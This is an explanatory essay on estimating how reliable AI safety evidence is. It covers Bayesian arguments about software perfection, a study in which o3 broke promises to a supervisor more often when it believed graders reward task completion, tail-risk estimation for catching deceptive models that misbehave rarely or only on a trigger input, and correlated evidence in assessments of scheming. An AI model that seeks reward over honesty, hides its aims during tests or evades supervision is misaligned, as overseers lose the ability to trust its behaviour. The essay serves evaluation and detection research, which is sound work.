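Experience from ordinary use has an advantage over tests because the conditions are real. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) examines how far a failure-free record can support a claim that software is perfect for a specific operating environment.

Laplace's rule can't show that a technique always works, because it starts by spreading belief evenly over all success rates. That gives zero credence to a rate of exactly 1, and no series of successes can raise a credence of zero. Anyone who thinks a perfect technique is possible has to give that possibility some credence before seeing the evidence. Suppose an assessor starts with 90% credence in a perfect success rate and spreads the other 10% evenly over all rates. After 100 successes, this assessor should be about 99.9% confident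 that the next million uses will all succeed. With the starting belief in Laplace's rule, the same 100 successes give a chance of about 0.01%.

The assessor also has to say how often the system would fail if it were imperfect. Few people could describe this belief as a full distribution, so Zhao and colleagues ask for only a few partial beliefs. They then in effect use the least favourable distribution that fits those beliefs, so the result is sure to be conservative.

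For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a system is perfect and 80% confident that an imperfect one would fail at least once in 1,000 uses on average. The least favourable belief puts the 80% at exactly one in 1,000 and the other 20% at a rate too low for anyone ever to see a failure. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the doubt about perfection is then 5.2%. It is 2.2% after 10,000, and more uses lower it no further. If the assessor had stated only the 90%, the doubt would have stayed at 10% however long the system ran, because an imperfect system could fail as rarely as one likes. (This is the difficulty that the weaker claim of quasi-perfection avoids.)

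An assumption this pessimistic can make the method useless, so Zhao and colleagues also exclude sets of beliefs that would generally seem unreasonable. They call the resulting probabilities potentially useful but don't claim that the numbers in their examples are realistic.

A sequel, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, adds the record of earlier systems built with the same development process as a second source of evidence. If several similar systems have run for a long time without failing, the process is probably good, which gives some reason to trust the new system before anyone has used it.

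A simple version of the argument shows how much such a record can change an estimate. An assessor thinks it equally likely that a process is excellent, so that 99% of its systems are perfect, or mediocre, so that only 50% are. The next system then has a 74.5% chance of being perfect. If five earlier systems were all perfect, that chance rises to 97%. But the assessor can know only that the five never failed in service. If an imperfect system has a 60% chance of never failing in service, five systems without a failure raise the chance that the next is perfect only to 87%.

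The argument suits software for nuclear plants better than it suits AI models. Each new generation of models is usually trained in a new way, has new abilities and does new kinds of work, so the process and the environment change together. A year without failures in customer support is evidence about how a model behaves in that job, but not about how it would behave as an agent with access to a company's servers, where it would meet conditions that never came up in customer support.

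### From one model to another

Most research on alignment techniques uses models other than the one a developer is about to deploy. The findings may not carry over to that model, and the work on reward-seeking shows how large this further uncertainty can be.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. A reward-seeking model and one that shares the developers' aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed the grader rewarded.

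They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training:

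| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the model's belief about what graders reward multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A developer who tested only the early version would have had little warning of the larger effect. A developer who tested the late version only while it believed that graders reward honesty would have recorded a failure rate of 9%, with no sign that the rate would be 87% under the other belief.

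The second authority in the documents matters because, in preliminary experiments with only one, models inferred that the others would want the same thing. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Putting the authorities in conflict removes this ambiguity. The researchers also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right authority each time.

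The gap between the rates is more informative than the absolute rates. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises to well below its starting level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. The grader's influence grew on average across 14 coding evaluations, but the trend varied between tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

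Another model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, showed a related effect. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. This supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating makes it more reward-seeking in general, but it doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning would do the same to gpt-oss-120b.

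The failed replication on Olmo 3 was vigji's project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. A developer using a recipe different from both o3's and Olmo 3's still has to decide what to expect from it.

Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of the chance that reinforcement learning will increase reward-seeking in a new recipe, if each recipe counts as one trial. The developer starts by treating every value as equally likely for the fraction of recipes that show this effect. After the o3 result alone, the chance for a new recipe is 2/3. If Olmo 3 definitely lacks the effect, the chance falls to 1/2. But a small project might have missed the effect. If it had only a 50% chance of detecting it, the chance for a new recipe falls only to about 63%.

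This treats the three recipes as interchangeable, and they may not be. A developer whose training closely resembles OpenAI's should give more weight to o3, and one who builds on Olmo 3 should give more weight to the failed replication. Even then, the reassurance covers only one trait. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that extra reinforcement learning made Olmo 3 mention tests more often, so its training did have side effects that matter for safety.

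### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that tests will miss them even under the right conditions. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* describes a research problem called low-probability estimation, which Wu and Hilton introduced in 2025. The task is to estimate the chance that a model's output has some property, given the model and an exact description of how its inputs are generated, when that chance is too small to measure by random sampling. AISI is interested mainly because an AI trying to escape supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision is bound to fail.

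Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains how such an estimate might work without anyone finding an input that causes a catastrophe. In its example, an AI suggests actions for engineering projects, and a detector flags catastrophic suggestions. If the detector flags an action only when its internal representation is too large in 20 particular directions at once, researchers could look inside the AI for the features that push the representation in each direction. If each feature is active for 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are active together is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

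Estimating the probability of failure from a model's internals could help detect deceptive models. A model that pretends to be harmless in tests will probably slip occasionally and act on its real aims. If it does so on one test input in ten million, a million tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, but an estimate based on its internals might still detect it. The estimate needn't be very accurate, because a harmless model would almost never take a complex catastrophic action by accident.

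The multiplication in the example is valid only if the events are independent. The Alignment Research Center describes a small network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again, and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. But a method that models the network one layer at a time does not retain how the first result was computed, so it treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that they agree. Assessors make the same kind of mistake when they multiply the failure rates of safeguards whose failures share a cause.

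In the experiments the article reports, these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, a standard approach that samples rare cases more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for the oversampling. No one yet knows how to build a reliable catastrophe detector, either.

Even a perfect method would estimate the failure rate only over the distribution of inputs that researchers specify. A deceptive model might misbehave only on one particular input that it predicts it will receive, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone will probably solve one day. If the distribution doesn't contain that input, an accurate estimate of the failure rate can be zero. Researchers can widen the distribution by adding noise or by having other AI systems write unusual inputs. The Alignment Research Center accepts that this won't catch every case and hopes eventually to use whatever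 information the model has about future inputs.

Tail-risk estimation could therefore replace billions of tests under specified conditions. A lower estimate would not reduce the separate uncertainty about whether those are the right conditions.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Before deploying a model, developers have to combine many such findings into one judgement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) calls this judgement an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming. The paper argues that the assessment can be dangerously overconfident even if every finding in it is correct within its stated uncertainty.

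Their example is a set of ten papers, each with evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten lose their value as evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 10% before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. Ten independent results are together 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if the system isn't scheming, which lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.01%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, in which case the results would be reassuring whether or not the system was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1.1%, a hundred times higher.

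An eleventh paper that relies on the theory would barely change the estimated chance of scheming, but a study of the theory itself could change it a great deal. If that study raised confidence in the theory from 90% to 99%, the estimate would fall to about 0.12%.

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with research by AI agents, which they expect to be more correlated than human research. Copies of one model share weights, training data and biases from the reward they were trained on. Human reviewers also share biases. And because agents can produce far more papers than people, an assessment may rest on too much evidence for anyone to check for hidden correlations.

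Comparing findings in pairs won't reveal every link, since the findings in a group can be dependent even when each pair looks independent. The links can also change suddenly. For example, many findings might hold only as long as models can't deliberately influence their own training. If a new model learned to do this, all those findings would fail at once.

Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the links easier to trace, but if an agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement. Safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show which conclusions depend on which assumptions and are used to calculate the probability of each conclusion. These are a partial remedy because they include only the assumptions that people have noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent design a few new studies that capture what a large body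 of research has found, so that people can check those studies instead.

Human science has always had shared assumptions and has made progress anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction needs safe opportunities to be wrong. An overconfident assessment of a powerful AI system could lead to its deployment before anyone finds the mistake. Their paper doesn't measure how strongly AI-written findings depend on one another, so it gives a reason to look for shared assumptions but no figure for how much to discount a real assessment.

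### Choosing what to study next

A developer who has separated the sources of doubt can choose research that addresses the largest one:

| Research | What it can make clearer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| more samples from the same test | one model's failure rate under those conditions | other conditions and other training runs |
| training with new seeds | how much chance in the repeated stages matters | flaws in the recipe or in earlier stages |
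| varying dates, signs of monitoring or beliefs about the grader | failures tied to those conditions | conditions that nobody has thought of |
| repeating a study on other recipes and larger models | how far a finding carries over | models unlike any in the studies |
| tail-risk estimation | failures too rare to sample | inputs outside the chosen distribution |
| testing an assumption that many findings share | doubt that affects all of them at once | assumptions that nobody has noticed |

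The first two rows suit a developer who roughly accepts the frequency reading and wants a more precise rate. The other rows matter more to someone unsure whether the technique fails systematically. They are usually harder to carry out, because there is no standard procedure for devising a good new condition or uncovering an unstated assumption.

The harder work can still be the better use of a budget. After 100 passes, the developer's doubt stood at about 1.2%, almost all of it about a flaw that those tests can't reveal. Passing a thousand more tests of the same kind would lower the doubt to 1.1%. A study with an even chance of exposing the hidden flaw would lower it to 0.6% if it found nothing.
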